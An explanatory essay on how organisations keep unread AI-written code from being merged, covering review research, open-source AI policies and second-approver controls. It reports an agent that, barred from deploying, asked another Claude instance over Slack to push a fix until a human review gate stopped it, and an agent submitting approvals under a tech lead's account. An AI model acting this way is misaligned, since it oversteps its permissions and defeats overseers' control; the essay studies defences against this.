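# Human Review and Understanding of AI-Written Code: How Organisations Keep Unread Code from Being Passed On

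## How code review works and why AI-written code strains it

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a program before the change goes into use. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out a strict form, the code inspection, in which a group met and went through the code line by line. Inspections found defects but took so much time that most teams moved to a lighter form, in which one or two colleagues open the change in a review tool when they have time and comment on lines that concern them. Both forms rely on the author understanding the code. That used to be a safe assumption, because few people could write a working change without understanding a good part of it. It is no longer safe when the code comes from a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code with little human input between steps. An engineer can describe a feature,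 get back several hundred lines, and pass them to a colleague without having read any of them.

### The path of a change

Suppose an engineer at an online shop has to fix a rounding error in the sales tax calculation. She makes a branch, a separate copy of the codebase where her edits affect nobody else, and changes the code there herself or has an agent do it. She then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes submitted for review before it joins the shared codebase. (Meta calls this a diff.) On the code-hosting site GitHub, a PR contains her description of the change, a line-by-line view of the edits, the discussion, and the results of automated checks (GitHub, *About pull requests*). She counts as the PR's author because she submits it and is responsible for it, even if an agent wrote all the code.

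The automated checks typically build the program, scan it for security weaknesses and run its tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with an expected one. For example, a test might check that 8.25% tax on $19.99 comes to $1.65. Tests cover only the cases that a person or agent thought to include, so a PR can pass all of them and still contain a bug that charges tax twice on gift cards.

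People then read the change. Google has described its review process, which nearly every change goes through. The author uploads a snapshot of the change and can check it herself before sending it to a reviewer. The reviewer comments on particular lines, and the author answers, revises and uploads again, sometimes for several rounds, until the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google asks for three kinds of approval. Another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable, a code owner (a person or team that must approve changes to a given part of the codebase) agrees that it belongs there, and someone with a credential in the programming language checks its style. One person often gives all three approvals, and most changes at Google get exactly one reviewer.

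A substantive review is a human review with at least one written comment, and a silent approval is an approval without any comment. The record of a silent approval does not show whether the reviewer spent an hour on the change or five seconds. Many teams also use AI review, in which a language model posts comments or a verdict on the PR.

Once reviewers have approved the change, the author can merge it, or accept it into the shared codebase. Many repositories disable the merge button until at least one collaborator has approved and the required checks have passed, as Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* explains. The company releases a new version to the live system minutes or weeks later. If the tax fix breaks the live checkout page, the shop has a production incident, a failure that affects users or operations. The quickest remedy is often a revert, a change that undoes the earlier one,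 and Google requires a review even for reverts.

### What review is for

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) is the standard study of why programmers review code. Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 developers at Microsoft review real changes and then interviewed them, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top motive, and 44% of programmers put it first. Improving the code in ways unrelated to correctness, such as making it more readable or removing dead code, came close behind. Programmers also wanted review to spread knowledge around the team, keep everyone aware of changes, and share ownership, so that more than one person knew each part of the codebase. Few ranked these first, yet all but one of the interviewees brought up knowledge transfer unprompted.

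The comments matched the motives poorly. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as a wrong condition in an if-statement, while 29% suggested code improvements. Comment counts are a crude measure of a review's value, because one comment that stops a data leak matters more than fifty about variable names. They also leave out whatever programmers fixed beforehand because they knew a colleague would look. Still, the interviews were consistent with the counts. One senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on formatting and missed a security problem.

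Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to the difficulty of understanding changes. Programmers said that finding defects requires a deeper understanding of the change than any other purpose of review, and a senior developer called "understanding the reason of the change" the most difficult part. Familiarity with the code matters a lot, since 91% said they take longer to review files they don't know, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper.

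Google requires code review and, in explaining why, ranks comprehension above correctness. The reviewer is usually the first person other than the author to see the code, so review gives the first sign of whether later maintainers will be able to follow it. Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that fully automating review with AI would look inevitable if review existed only to find defects, but that a team that also learns its own system through review could lose more by automating it.

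### How much code a person can review

The usual advice on the size of a code review goes back to one study from 2006. SmartBear, which sells review software, followed 50 developers of Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing product for ten months and collected data on 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, the company's own summary on AgileConnection, measures a review's effectiveness by defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. Density dropped steeply once a review went above 200 lines, so SmartBear called 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. It advised reviewers to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It thought that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code at all.

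These numbers are still quoted as if they applied everywhere, but the study is too weak to support that. Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* goes through the full chapter and lists the problems. SmartBear, which sells the tool, ran the study itself, without a control group. It didn't fully trust the defect log in its own software, so it counted defects by hand in a random sample of 300 reviews, 61% of which had found no defects.

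The results are also hard to reconcile. The study reports that reviewers found defects at a roughly constant hourly rate whatever the size of the change, and that reading speed had no clear relation to size. Defects per line equal defects per hour divided by lines per hour, so if both findings were exactly true, defects per line could not fall as changes grew. A few unusually high rates among the smallest reviews may explain some of the discrepancy. The milder claim that people miss more when they rush or tire is easier to believe than the exact cut-offs.

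In about 15% of the reviews SmartBear studied, the author had annotated the change for the reviewer beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects. SmartBear thought that explaining the code might make authors reread it and fix their own mistakes, or that the notes might lull reviewers into just checking that the code matched them. After reading 300 such reviews, SmartBear settled on the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. Conley found the second more believable from experience and wanted to see how often reviewers caught defects in annotated lines, which the study doesn't report.

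All of this concerns people reading code that other people wrote. In *What Changes in Code Review When AI Writes the First Draft*, Monn concedes that nobody has rerun the study on AI output, but argues that the limits also apply to AI-written code because they come from the reader. That seems right for fatigue but is less clear for reading speed, since reviewers may read tidy agent-written code faster without understanding it any better.

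### What changes when the author has not read the code

According to Osmani (2026) in *Agentic Code Review*, review used to keep up because experienced engineers happened to read code faster than their junior colleagues could write it. Agents now produce code faster than experienced engineers can review it. That alone would only lengthen the queue, but a change that its submitter hasn't read also gives the reviewer a different job.

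In the sales tax example, an engineer who wrote the fix herself knows why she rounds each item and not the whole order, and she can answer a reviewer's question about it in a minute. Bacchelli and Bird heard that reviewers at Microsoft went to talk to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time. But if an agent wrote the fix and moved the rounding into a function that refunds also use, an engineer who didn't read the code can't say whether anyone intended that. She can ask the agent, but its answer may be a plausible story with no connection to anything the shop wanted. The reviewer, who knows less about the task than she does, is left to do the reading she skipped. He or she has to work out what the change does and guess what it is for before judging whether it is right.

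*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this at a large multinational software company, based on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590. Among respondents who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 49% said they now more often encounter authors who cannot explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happens less often. One interviewee kept getting the reply "AI just did this and I left it like that". Another used to read trusted colleagues' code less closely but now scrutinises every PR as if an intern had written it.

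The survey's results are mixed, though. 47% of respondents said that PR descriptions lack needed context less often than before, while 20% said more often. The improvement may be because agents write thorough descriptions. Respondents reported no clear change in how often missing author reasoning hinders an effective review. These are the impressions of the 9% of invitees who answered. Authors who can't explain their code seem to have become more common but not the norm, as 24% of respondents run into one at least half the time.

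If the reviewer gives up and approves the change anyway, nobody on the team has understood it. This widens the gap between how the system works and what the team knows about it. Some writers call this gap cognitive debt.

### Sustainable pace

The idea that a team should limit its own speed is older than coding agents. In *Extreme Programming*, Beck (1999) included a "Forty Hour Week" among the rules of the development method he was promoting. Under this rule, programmers go home at five and may work a week of overtime once or twice a year. If they need a second week in a row, something else is wrong with the project. Beck argued that rested programmers think of the one more test that breaks the system, and that a method which keeps much of its knowledge in people's heads depends on those people staying. In *Extreme Programming Installed*, Jeffries, Anderson and Hendrickson (2000) recall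 that the team on an early project using the method worked nights and weekends for a few weeks, and later found that much of that work was bad.

According to Agile Alliance's *Sustainable Pace*, Beck later proposed the broader name "sustainable pace" for a rate of work that a team could keep up indefinitely. The principles behind the Agile Manifesto of 2001 extend the idea beyond programmers to sponsors and users, all of whom should be able to "maintain a constant pace indefinitely". The evidence for a sustainable pace is weaker than its reputation suggests. Agile Alliance reports a consensus that overtime hurts productivity in manufacturing, but few studies of knowledge workers, and one review found the evidence on software inconclusive.

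Beck's forty-hour rule limited how much code a team produced because people wrote the code. An agent can write code all night while the team still works forty hours a week, so the strain falls on the people who review it.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical team, eight engineers each open five 150-line PRs a week. One colleague reviews each PR, and everyone reads at 300 lines an hour. SmartBear saw the best results below that pace. Then agents double both the number of PRs and their size.

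| | Before agents | With agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRs per week | 40 | 80 |
| Lines per PR | 150 | 300 |
| Lines to read per week | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| Hours of reading, whole team | 20 | 80 |
| Hours of reading, each engineer | 2.5 | 10 |

Together, the two doublings quadruple the amount of reading. Houck reports nearly as much growth at Meta. Team size doesn't affect the last row, because hiring more engineers who use agents in the same way increases the number of readers and the amount of reading in the same proportion.

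Ten hours of review a week is feasible, since the median respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues already reported six to ten. But it is a quarter of a forty-hour week, and Houck cites earlier research in which developers wanted to spend only about 7% of their time on review, or a little under three hours. It is also optimistic to assume that the team can split the work evenly. If only two senior engineers know the code well enough to review it, each one's weekly reading rises from ten hours to forty. If the team instead keeps review to its original 20 hours, it has to read 1,200 lines an hour, which is faster than the rate at which SmartBear concluded that reviewers were not looking at the code.

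The example may overstate the total because its PRs are large. Monn quotes industry data with a median of 72 lines in June 2026, although the total depends on the mean, which a few huge PRs can pull well above the median. The example may also understate the total, since it leaves out second rounds of review, questions to the author, and the surrounding code that a reviewer has to read to understand the change.

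Organisations have responded in five broad ways. Some make authors understand their code before anyone else reviews it. Some require a second person to approve every change. Others let the team produce code only as fast as people can review it. A fourth group keeps human review for risky changes and leaves the rest to automation. The most radical approach is the software factory, a development process in which agents write and check the code and people do not read it. The choice depends on three disputed questions: whether human review still works when output rises, whether people lose their understanding of the codebase and what harm that does, and whether AI review and tests can replace a human reader.

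## The first position: authors must understand their code before anyone else reviews it

The first position places requirements on the people who use agents rather than on the agents. Whoever submits a change is responsible for it, even if an agent wrote it, and must read and understand it before asking a colleague to review it. Most people who hold this position accept AI-written code but object to authors who don't read it and leave that to the reviewer.

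The fullest version of the argument comes from LLVM, a collection of compiler tools that many programming languages rely on. According to LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy*, its maintainers (the people who look after an open-source project and decide what goes into it) often reviewed whatever strangers sent, because posting a change suggested that someone might become a long-term contributor. A change that took one prompt is weaker evidence of that, and it still takes time to review. LLVM calls unreviewed AI output an "extractive contribution" because it shifts design and review work onto maintainers. Under its "golden rule", the project should gain more from a contribution than its maintainers lose by reviewing it.

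Another argument for the rule is efficiency. The engineer who asked for the sales tax fix knows what the shop wanted, so she can probably spot in a few minutes that the agent has changed refunds as well, while her reviewer would first have to work out what the task was. But if all eight engineers in the hypothetical team read their own changes at 300 lines an hour, each spends ten hours a week on it, on top of the ten hours spent on colleagues' changes. Quicker reviews should save some of that time. The rest limits how much each engineer can submit, which supporters of the rule may well consider a benefit.

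### Chromium's policy, clause by clause

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a short AI Coding Policy that sorts its rules into what authors must, should and may do.

Authors must review and understand all their code and documentation changes before sending them for review, "with or without AI tooling". They must check correctness, design, security and style, which is roughly what a reviewer checks. Because the rule also covers hand-written code, nobody has to find out whether AI wrote a change before enforcing it.

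Authors should also be able to answer reviewers' questions about the change. The policy does not define understanding in any other way. In the sales tax example, the engineer would have to know why the rounding moved into a shared function and how that affects refunds.

The next clause concerns committers, who are contributors with trusted status in the project. Chromium requires two committers to review every change, and an author who is a committer counts as one of them. A committer who submits code without reading it therefore removes half of the required human review, and the record does not show that this happened.

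This may be why the penalty is aimed at committers. Any account that sends out changes "not actually understood by the human behind the account" risks losing committer status, and further violations after a warning may lead to a ban. Outside contributors have no committer status, so they face only the ban. The offence is sending a change for review without understanding it, so an author can break the rule even if the code works. The policy doesn't explain how to determine whether an author understood a change.

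Under Chromium's policy, authors should also tell reviewers which AI-assisted parts they are not confident about, and they may describe how they used AI, for instance by including the prompt. Chromium mentions a precedent for uploading automatically generated code first and manual edits separately, so that reviewers can tell them apart. Authors must also attest that the code is their "original creation", whether or not they used AI. It is unclear what this means for a change that an agent wrote from a single prompt, which the policy elsewhere allows.

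### How other projects' rules compare

Most projects still have no written rules of this kind. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026). Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

The table compares Chromium with LLVM, the Linux kernel, the Linux distribution Debian, and a ban on AI contributions that Debian's developers rejected in 2026.

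| Project | What the author must do | Disclosure | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chromium | Review and understand everything before sending it, and be able to answer questions | Optional, though authors should flag AI-assisted parts they are unsure of | Possible loss of committer status, and a possible ban after a warning |
| LLVM | Read and review all AI output first, and be able to answer questions | Expected for substantial AI content | A standard request for justification, an "extractive" label, then moderators |
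| Linux kernel | Review, understand and be able to defend everything | Expected: tools, prompts, affected parts and testing | Each maintainer decides, and may reject without detailed review |
| Debian | Understand, review and test AI output | Encouraged | No new procedure |
| Rejected Debian ban | Use no AI for direct contributions | None needed | Trust in good faith |

LLVM adopted its policy after a rise in "nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to the commit message, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The policy goes further than Chromium's in several ways. It bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, including AI reviewers that post comments nobody has checked. It strongly recommends that contributors write their own PR descriptions, and it forbids using AI on issues that maintainers have set aside for beginners, because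 those issues are meant to teach newcomers the codebase. The maintainers alone judge whether a contribution is worth their time, and they can ask moderators to lock the discussion if the author doesn't improve the contribution.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, in force since January 2026, tell people not to submit what they cannot defend. A maintainer who doubts a submission can ask for more explanation or testing, move it down the queue, or reject it. On the Linux kernel mailing list, Dan Carpenter proposed a sentence asking people not to start public review until they had carefully reviewed their own patches, but the final guidelines don't include it. A companion document, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the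 right to contribute the code. The document also requires the AI to try to build a demonstration of any bug that isn't trivial before writing a fix, to state what it could not test, and never to send anything itself. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a documented consensus, promised to put it in writing but did not commit to enforcing it.

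Debian's developers chose among eight proposals in August 2026. The winning proposal in the *General Resolution* (2026) expects contributors to understand, review and test AI output, and calls blindly uploading it inconsistent with Debian's established practices. It leaves disclosure of AI use voluntary. A rival proposal said contributors "should disclose" significant use, but lost to the winner by 203 votes to 148 in Debian's published tally.

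The ban did much worse. It needed three times as many votes as "none of the above", because it would have amended Debian's founding Social Contract, and it got 144 against 257. Its drafter, Matthias Geiger, borrowed ideas and wording from a ban that the Linux distribution Gentoo adopted in 2024 and from the discussion of one at GNOME's image viewer Loupe. Geiger argued partly from copyright and ethics, but he also said that new contributors who depend on AI strain reviewers and don't learn enough to replace the ones who burn out. He conceded that enforcement could be a challenge and called the ban a statement of intent.

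A ban is harder to enforce than Chromium's rule because maintainers have to establish that AI wrote the code, which a contributor can deny. Under Chromium's rule, they only need to conclude that the author doesn't understand the code.

### What companies ask for before a colleague looks

A company can build the author's duties into its tools. The lightest option is a self-review step, where the author reads the change in the review tool before requesting a reviewer. Many teams also expect the program to build and pass its automated checks before review. Houck argues that much of today's review burden is self-inflicted, because teams have known for years that they should keep changes small, describe them properly and run the checks before asking anyone to review them.

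AI review is the newer addition. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) describe the team that makes Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Review there runs continuously while people work, "more like spellcheck", and Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before anyone asks a human to look. The three summarise the code author's responsibility as "You land it, you own it". Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that runs as part of the company's automated checks. Todoist, which makes to-do list software, uses an AI reviewer alongside human review. It does about 4,500 reviews a month at under $2 each, according to Prasad (2026) in *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2*.

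Reviewers sometimes impose the order themselves. GitHub's *The executive's guide* quotes a developer who requests an AI review if no colleague has already requested one, works on something else, and reads the AI's comments when they come back.

Some teams also ask for a written plan or statement of intent. For the sales tax fix, it might state that the shop must round tax on each item and that refunds must stay as they are. A reviewer can compare the code with the statement and notice that refunds have changed. The statement must be written before the code, because one that the agent writes from the finished code will match that code even if it doesn't do what the shop wanted.

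Proof of testing works best when it fits the change. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues suggested a rollback note for database changes and screen-reader evidence for accessibility changes. For the tax fix, the proof could be the receipt from a test purchase made with a gift card.

An agent can pass the build and an AI review without the author's help. A plan written in advance and a purchase made by hand are better evidence that a person was involved, though an agent can also fake or perform these.

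### Huston's attempt to build a gate

In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate Huston (2026) tried to work out which machine checks should form a gate that a PR must pass before its author can request human review. Huston, a former Google engineer who has managed large engineering organisations, had heard many complaints about colleagues who submit code without thinking about it.

Huston chose a team with an open-source codebase whose members varied in skill and AI adoption. Claude collected 4,176 review comments and summaries that twelve reviewers had written on more than 1,700 PRs over about 20 months. One agent per reviewer looked for patterns in what that person flagged, and together the agents found about 300. Another agent merged these patterns into 67 themes, which Claude turned into 57 checks. Claude set aside 16 norms that authors had sometimes disputed and recommended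 against enforcing them mechanically. It then went through about 500 PRs merged over the previous six weeks and identified which checks each PR would have failed when the first reviewer saw it.

More than half the PRs would have failed at least one check. Together they had about 700 problems, and 71% of these never came up in review. The rate depended heavily on the kind of problem:

| Kind of check | Number of checks | Problems raised by people or AI reviewers | Problems raised by people |
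| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement, such as handling of concurrency | 12 | 75% | 43% |
| Style | 11 | 32% | 22% |
| Tests | 8 | 14% | 9% |
| Automated build and code analysis | 26 | 10% | 5% |

The 75% is probably too high, as Huston points out. Claude derived the checks from these reviewers' own comments and could see the review history while applying them. It also simulated the automated checks instead of running them. A second pass over every eighth PR matched about nine in ten of the high-confidence findings.

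Taken at face value, the table is a good argument for a gate, since machines are good at noticing mechanical problems that people often miss. Reviewers were also inconsistent, raising between none and 38% of the problems in the PRs they reviewed. In 65 cases, a reviewer flagged a problem on one PR and let the same problem through on another.

Huston then checked whether the misses had mattered. Of 345 unflagged problems that Claude could trace forward, 20 were in lines that a later fix changed. Comparable new code in the same PRs would have produced about 17, so the difference could easily be chance. Only about half of the 20 fixes plausibly concerned the problem the check described. The follow-up lasted between two and 42 days and counted only fixes, so it could not detect slower harms, such as a design that makes the next change harder. Even so, the result made Huston less confident that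 the misses mattered.

The experiment also showed that the team had never agreed on some of its rules. Only half the reviewers raised the most common architectural objection. A team has to settle such disagreements before it builds a gate, and settling them may be worthwhile even without one.

For the first position, a more basic limitation is that the gate checks only the code, so it can't establish whether the author understands it. An engineer could tell an agent to keep fixing whatever the gate rejects until the code passes, and never read a line of it. The reviewer would have fewer tedious comments to write, but would still be the first person to read the change.

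### What reviewers ask for

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* is a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, published in October 2026. Rahman and colleagues emailed developers from open-source projects and also recruited through LinkedIn. Nearly half the respondents had reviewed more than 40 PRs they believed were substantially AI-written, and 78% reported that the number of PRs needing review had grown since such PRs became common.

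Few respondents rejected AI-written PRs on principle, but most wanted something from the author first. Asked about stricter entry criteria, 67% chose passing checks or tests, 57% a clear description or intent, and 42% evidence that a known human would maintain the code. Only 19% applied the same criteria regardless of who or what wrote the code. The most common reason to put off a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (65%), compared with 51% each for very large changes and missing tests.

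When a PR claimed to reorganise code without changing its behaviour and passed all automated checks, 52% of respondents were likely to accept it without further explanation if a person had written it, compared with 20% if AI had. The true gap is probably smaller, because the questionnaire always asked about human-written code first and its wording for AI-written code put more stress on human explanation.

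Respondents also described resentment. One wrote that it feels unfair and unsustainable "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Others said they no longer write long educational comments on what looks like unmodified AI output. Rahman and colleagues call the work left for the reviewer "reviewability debt".

These are all self-reports from a self-selected group. They show that many reviewers want authors to do more before asking for review, but not that PRs meeting these demands contain fewer defects or take less time to review.

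### Can anyone check that the author understands?

The main objection to the first position is that nobody can verify that authors understand their code. An author can paste the reviewer's question into the agent and paste the agent's answer back. Newman and colleagues found that authors who can't explain their changes have become more common, but this finding includes only the authors who get caught.

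Rahman and colleagues accept part of this. A fluent description used to suggest that someone had thought about the change, but AI can now write one with little effort. They put more trust in how the author behaves during the review. When respondents rated what makes an AI-written PR from a newcomer credible, 82% gave high marks to professional responses to feedback and 81% to proper evidence of testing, but only 23% to an active GitHub profile. Rahman and colleagues argue that it is hard to respond well to feedback without understanding the change. This is less convincing now that an agent with access to the codebase can often answer written questions about its own work, so a good written answer may only show that the author asked the agent.

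The better reply is that these rules can work without proof. Kernel maintainers may reject a submission without detailed review if its author can't defend it, and LLVM's maintainers decide for themselves whether a contribution is worth their time. The author has to convince the reviewer, who can otherwise stop reviewing. But a maintainer who acts on suspicion will sometimes turn away an honest beginner, and most respondents seemed wary of that. Faced with a suspected low-effort PR from a newcomer, 56% would ask the contributor to demonstrate understanding before review, and only 13% would close a PR that looked like unmodified AI output.

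The rule should also work better among people who deal with each other repeatedly. A colleague can walk over and ask why refunds now use the new rounding function, and it is hard for the author to consult an agent unnoticed during that conversation. A Chromium committer who submits dozens of changes takes the risk dozens of times, and could lose a status that was hard to earn. A stranger who sends one PR and never returns has little to lose. So the objection is strongest for open-source projects that get many changes from strangers, which are also the ones that have written most of the rules.

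If the agent misunderstood the task, it will probably defend its misunderstanding in its answers. When the author relays those answers, a reviewer who thinks they are the author's own will give them more weight than they deserve.

### Disclosure

Telling reviewers that AI helped with a change is separate from understanding it, because an author can fully disclose the use of an agent without having read the code, or hide that use and still understand every line.

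Disclosure can still help reviewers decide how to approach the code. One respondent to the survey by Rahman and colleagues asks which parts AI generated and which parts the author edited, to know where to concentrate. A kernel maintainer who knows the prompt can suggest a better one instead of correcting the code line by line.

In July 2026, kernel developers argued over the value of disclosing AI use in patches. Their rules then asked for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and the model version. Brauner (2026) proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the details gave companies free advertising and maintainers little information. Jeff Layton wanted to abolish the tag. Pinchart (2026) quotes him as saying that many people tried in good faith to use it but not everyone did, and that it wasn't clear why the project was collecting the information. According to Corbet (2026),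 at least one maintainer was already removing the tags from patches before applying them.

Vlastimil Babka objected that the rule could not be enforced. A contributor can deny using AI, and nobody can prove otherwise, however obvious the signs. If reviewers then treat disclosed AI code more harshly, they punish honest contributors and encourage them to keep quiet. Pinchart replied that concealment also carries a penalty, because kernel development depends largely on trust and maintainers will be stricter with a contributor who deceives them. He admitted he couldn't tell whether disclosure or concealment carried the larger penalty.

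Others thought the tag recorded the wrong thing. In a message that Brauner quotes, one participant wanted to know how much of the work AI had done, from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Only the last option would show a reviewer whether the author understands the code, and nobody is likely to choose it. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a milder version that lists whether AI helped with design, code or tests. The kernel's rules now ask for the short tag, and the separate guidelines still request the fuller account of tools and prompts.

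Debian's reviewers may not be told that a contributor used an LLM. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes that reviewers still have to go by the change itself, as they did a year earlier.

How much they lose by that is uncertain, because experiments on labelling code as AI-written have had conflicting results. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) summarise three in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. In one, 37 students accepted changes labelled as machine-written slightly less often, though the machine was a repair tool that predates language models. In another, 28 students who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better at repairing it. The largest, by Singh and colleagues, asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically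 supported effect on their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions.

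## The second position: a second person must approve every change

Under the second position, no change can merge until another person has approved it, however carefully the author has read the code, because an author who understands a change can still be wrong about it. Most organisations that hold this position also expect authors to review their own work first, but they don't rely on that review.

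### Why a second person

People check code against what they meant it to do. Suppose the engineer in the sales tax example thinks tax is rounded on each item, but the shop's accountants round it once per order. She asks the agent for the wrong rule, and the agent implements it correctly and adds tests that expect the wrong totals. She can read every line without finding the error, because the code and tests match what she intended. A colleague who has dealt with the accountants would probably notice it.

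Some teams apply the same reasoning to AI agents. On the Claude Code team, according to Osmani, Lunt and Wang, a second agent reviews a change in a fresh context before the pull request is opened, so it doesn't start from the first agent's view of the task. This supports having an independent reviewer, though not necessarily a human one. The case for requiring a person rests more on accountability and control of the live system.

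GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, from 2025, describes the pull request as a social contract under which "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it". GitHub holds the developer who merges the change accountable. This requires less than the second position, because authors often merge their own changes. A required approval puts a second person's name on the record, and that person knows colleagues will ask them questions if the change breaks something.

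The security argument is that no single account should be able to change a live system, because someone might steal its password or its owner might hold a grudge. Agents add another danger, because an attacker can hide instructions in text that an agent reads (prompt injection). Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* lists a compromised or prompt-injected agent among the threats that Anthropic designs against.

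Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, also describes a case without an attacker. Anthropic has an agent that investigates failures and may write fixes but not deploy them. After a model upgrade, this agent used Slack to ask another Claude instance, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits must account for which other agents it can reach. For the second position, this means that two agents with separate permissions aren't two independent parties if one will do what the other asks.

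### How software enforces the rule

Code-hosting sites can enforce the rule so nobody has to remember it. An administrator protects the main branch, the shared copy of the code from which the company releases software. Code can then reach that branch only through a PR with the required number of approvals. On GitHub, authors can't approve their own PRs.

A code-owner file is a text file in the repository that sets who must approve a change by matching folders or file names to people or teams. One line might assign the tax folder to the payments team, and another the refunds folder to customer service. If the agent's tax fix also changes the refund code, the site requires approval from both teams, so customer service learns about the change before it reaches customers.

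These files have some common faults. tianpan.co (2026) reports that in some audits of large codebases, about one file in eight had no owner. Overlapping rules can require several teams to review one change, and a PR can get stuck because the only person who may approve it is on holiday. These problems are partly hidden when people write the code, because they mostly change code that their own team owns. An agent told to fix something everywhere doesn't keep to one team's code.

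An approval also has to apply to the code that merges. Otherwise an engineer could get twenty lines approved and then add two hundred. Code-hosting sites can dismiss an approval when new code arrives, which sends the PR back to the reviewer. GitHub has a stricter option that requires someone other than the last person to add code to approve the latest version. This prevents a reviewer who adds a fix to a colleague's PR from then giving the required approval. These rules can slow merging, because even correcting a typo can mean waiting for another approval.

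Administrators also have to protect the approval rules. GitLab, a rival of GitHub, requires approval by default if an approval policy is invalid or the software can't evaluate it. Anthropic's approval tool reads its policy from the default branch, normally the main one, and applies the strictest matching rule, so a PR can't loosen the policy for itself. Someone could still merge a looser policy first, which is a good reason to give the policy file a strict code owner.

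### When one person fills both roles

GitHub doesn't let an account approve a PR that it opened. If an engineer writes the tax fix and opens the PR herself, she can't approve it. If she tells an agent to write the fix and the agent opens the PR from its own account, GitHub treats the agent as the author, so she can approve the change and merge it. The record then shows an author and a seemingly independent reviewer, but only one person took part, and she may not have read the code.

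GitHub has closed this gap for its own agent, Copilot. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, an engineer's approval of a Copilot PR doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* describes the restriction as applying to the developer who asked for the PR, and says it keeps the review before merging independent. The restriction depends on GitHub being able to identify who gave Copilot the task. For another company's agent, a team can get much the same protection by requiring two approvals on any PR opened by a bot account, since the engineer behind it can give only one.

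A similar gap existed earlier in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A user could have a script supply the required approval for a PR and merge a change that nobody else had reviewed. GitHub (2022) added a setting to stop Actions from approving PRs, but left such approvals enabled by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

An agent can also approve other people's work under a human's name. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a paper by Adam Manji, describes this happening at the financial startup Bashi AI, where Manji is the technical lead. Of 263 merges that needed a second person's approval, 71 rested only on approvals that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. The agent had submitted all 86 of the account's approvals on his engineers' PRs in that period. GitHub logged them as his, and he had kept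 no record of which ones he had decided himself. The summary's remedy is to give agents their own accounts and no access to the protection settings. This is one small company's experience, but any team whose agents use an engineer's login could have the same problem without knowing it.

Platforms now also offer AI approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that Copilot's approval could count towards the required number of approvals. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Anthropic followed in November with Claude Approvals, which is in beta. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic advises most customers to begin in a mode that only observes.

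Anthropic's product documentation, *Claude Approvals*, describes how a PR can merge without a second person reviewing it. A team sets the number of people who must approve, but the author can be one of them, so requiring two people guarantees one reader besides the author, and requiring one guarantees none. If the number is zero, a bot's PR can merge without any person having seen it. If GitHub requires a single approval, Claude can provide it. Claude can also approve an unreviewed change, because a rule that lets it approve doesn't start a review. A team that wants a second person has to require approval from someone who isn't an author.

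Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev. 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 14% said they had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey. The results don't show that people at those organisations have stopped approving changes.

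### What outside rules require

Companies that handle payment cards must follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, has the most explicit second-reader rule of the three discussed here. Under requirement 6.2.3.1, if a company manually reviews its own software before release, the reviewer must be someone other than the author and must know secure coding and review techniques. Management must then approve the code. Someone formally responsible for releases can act as management if they are neither the author nor the reviewer. A change to the shop's card payment code could therefore need three people.

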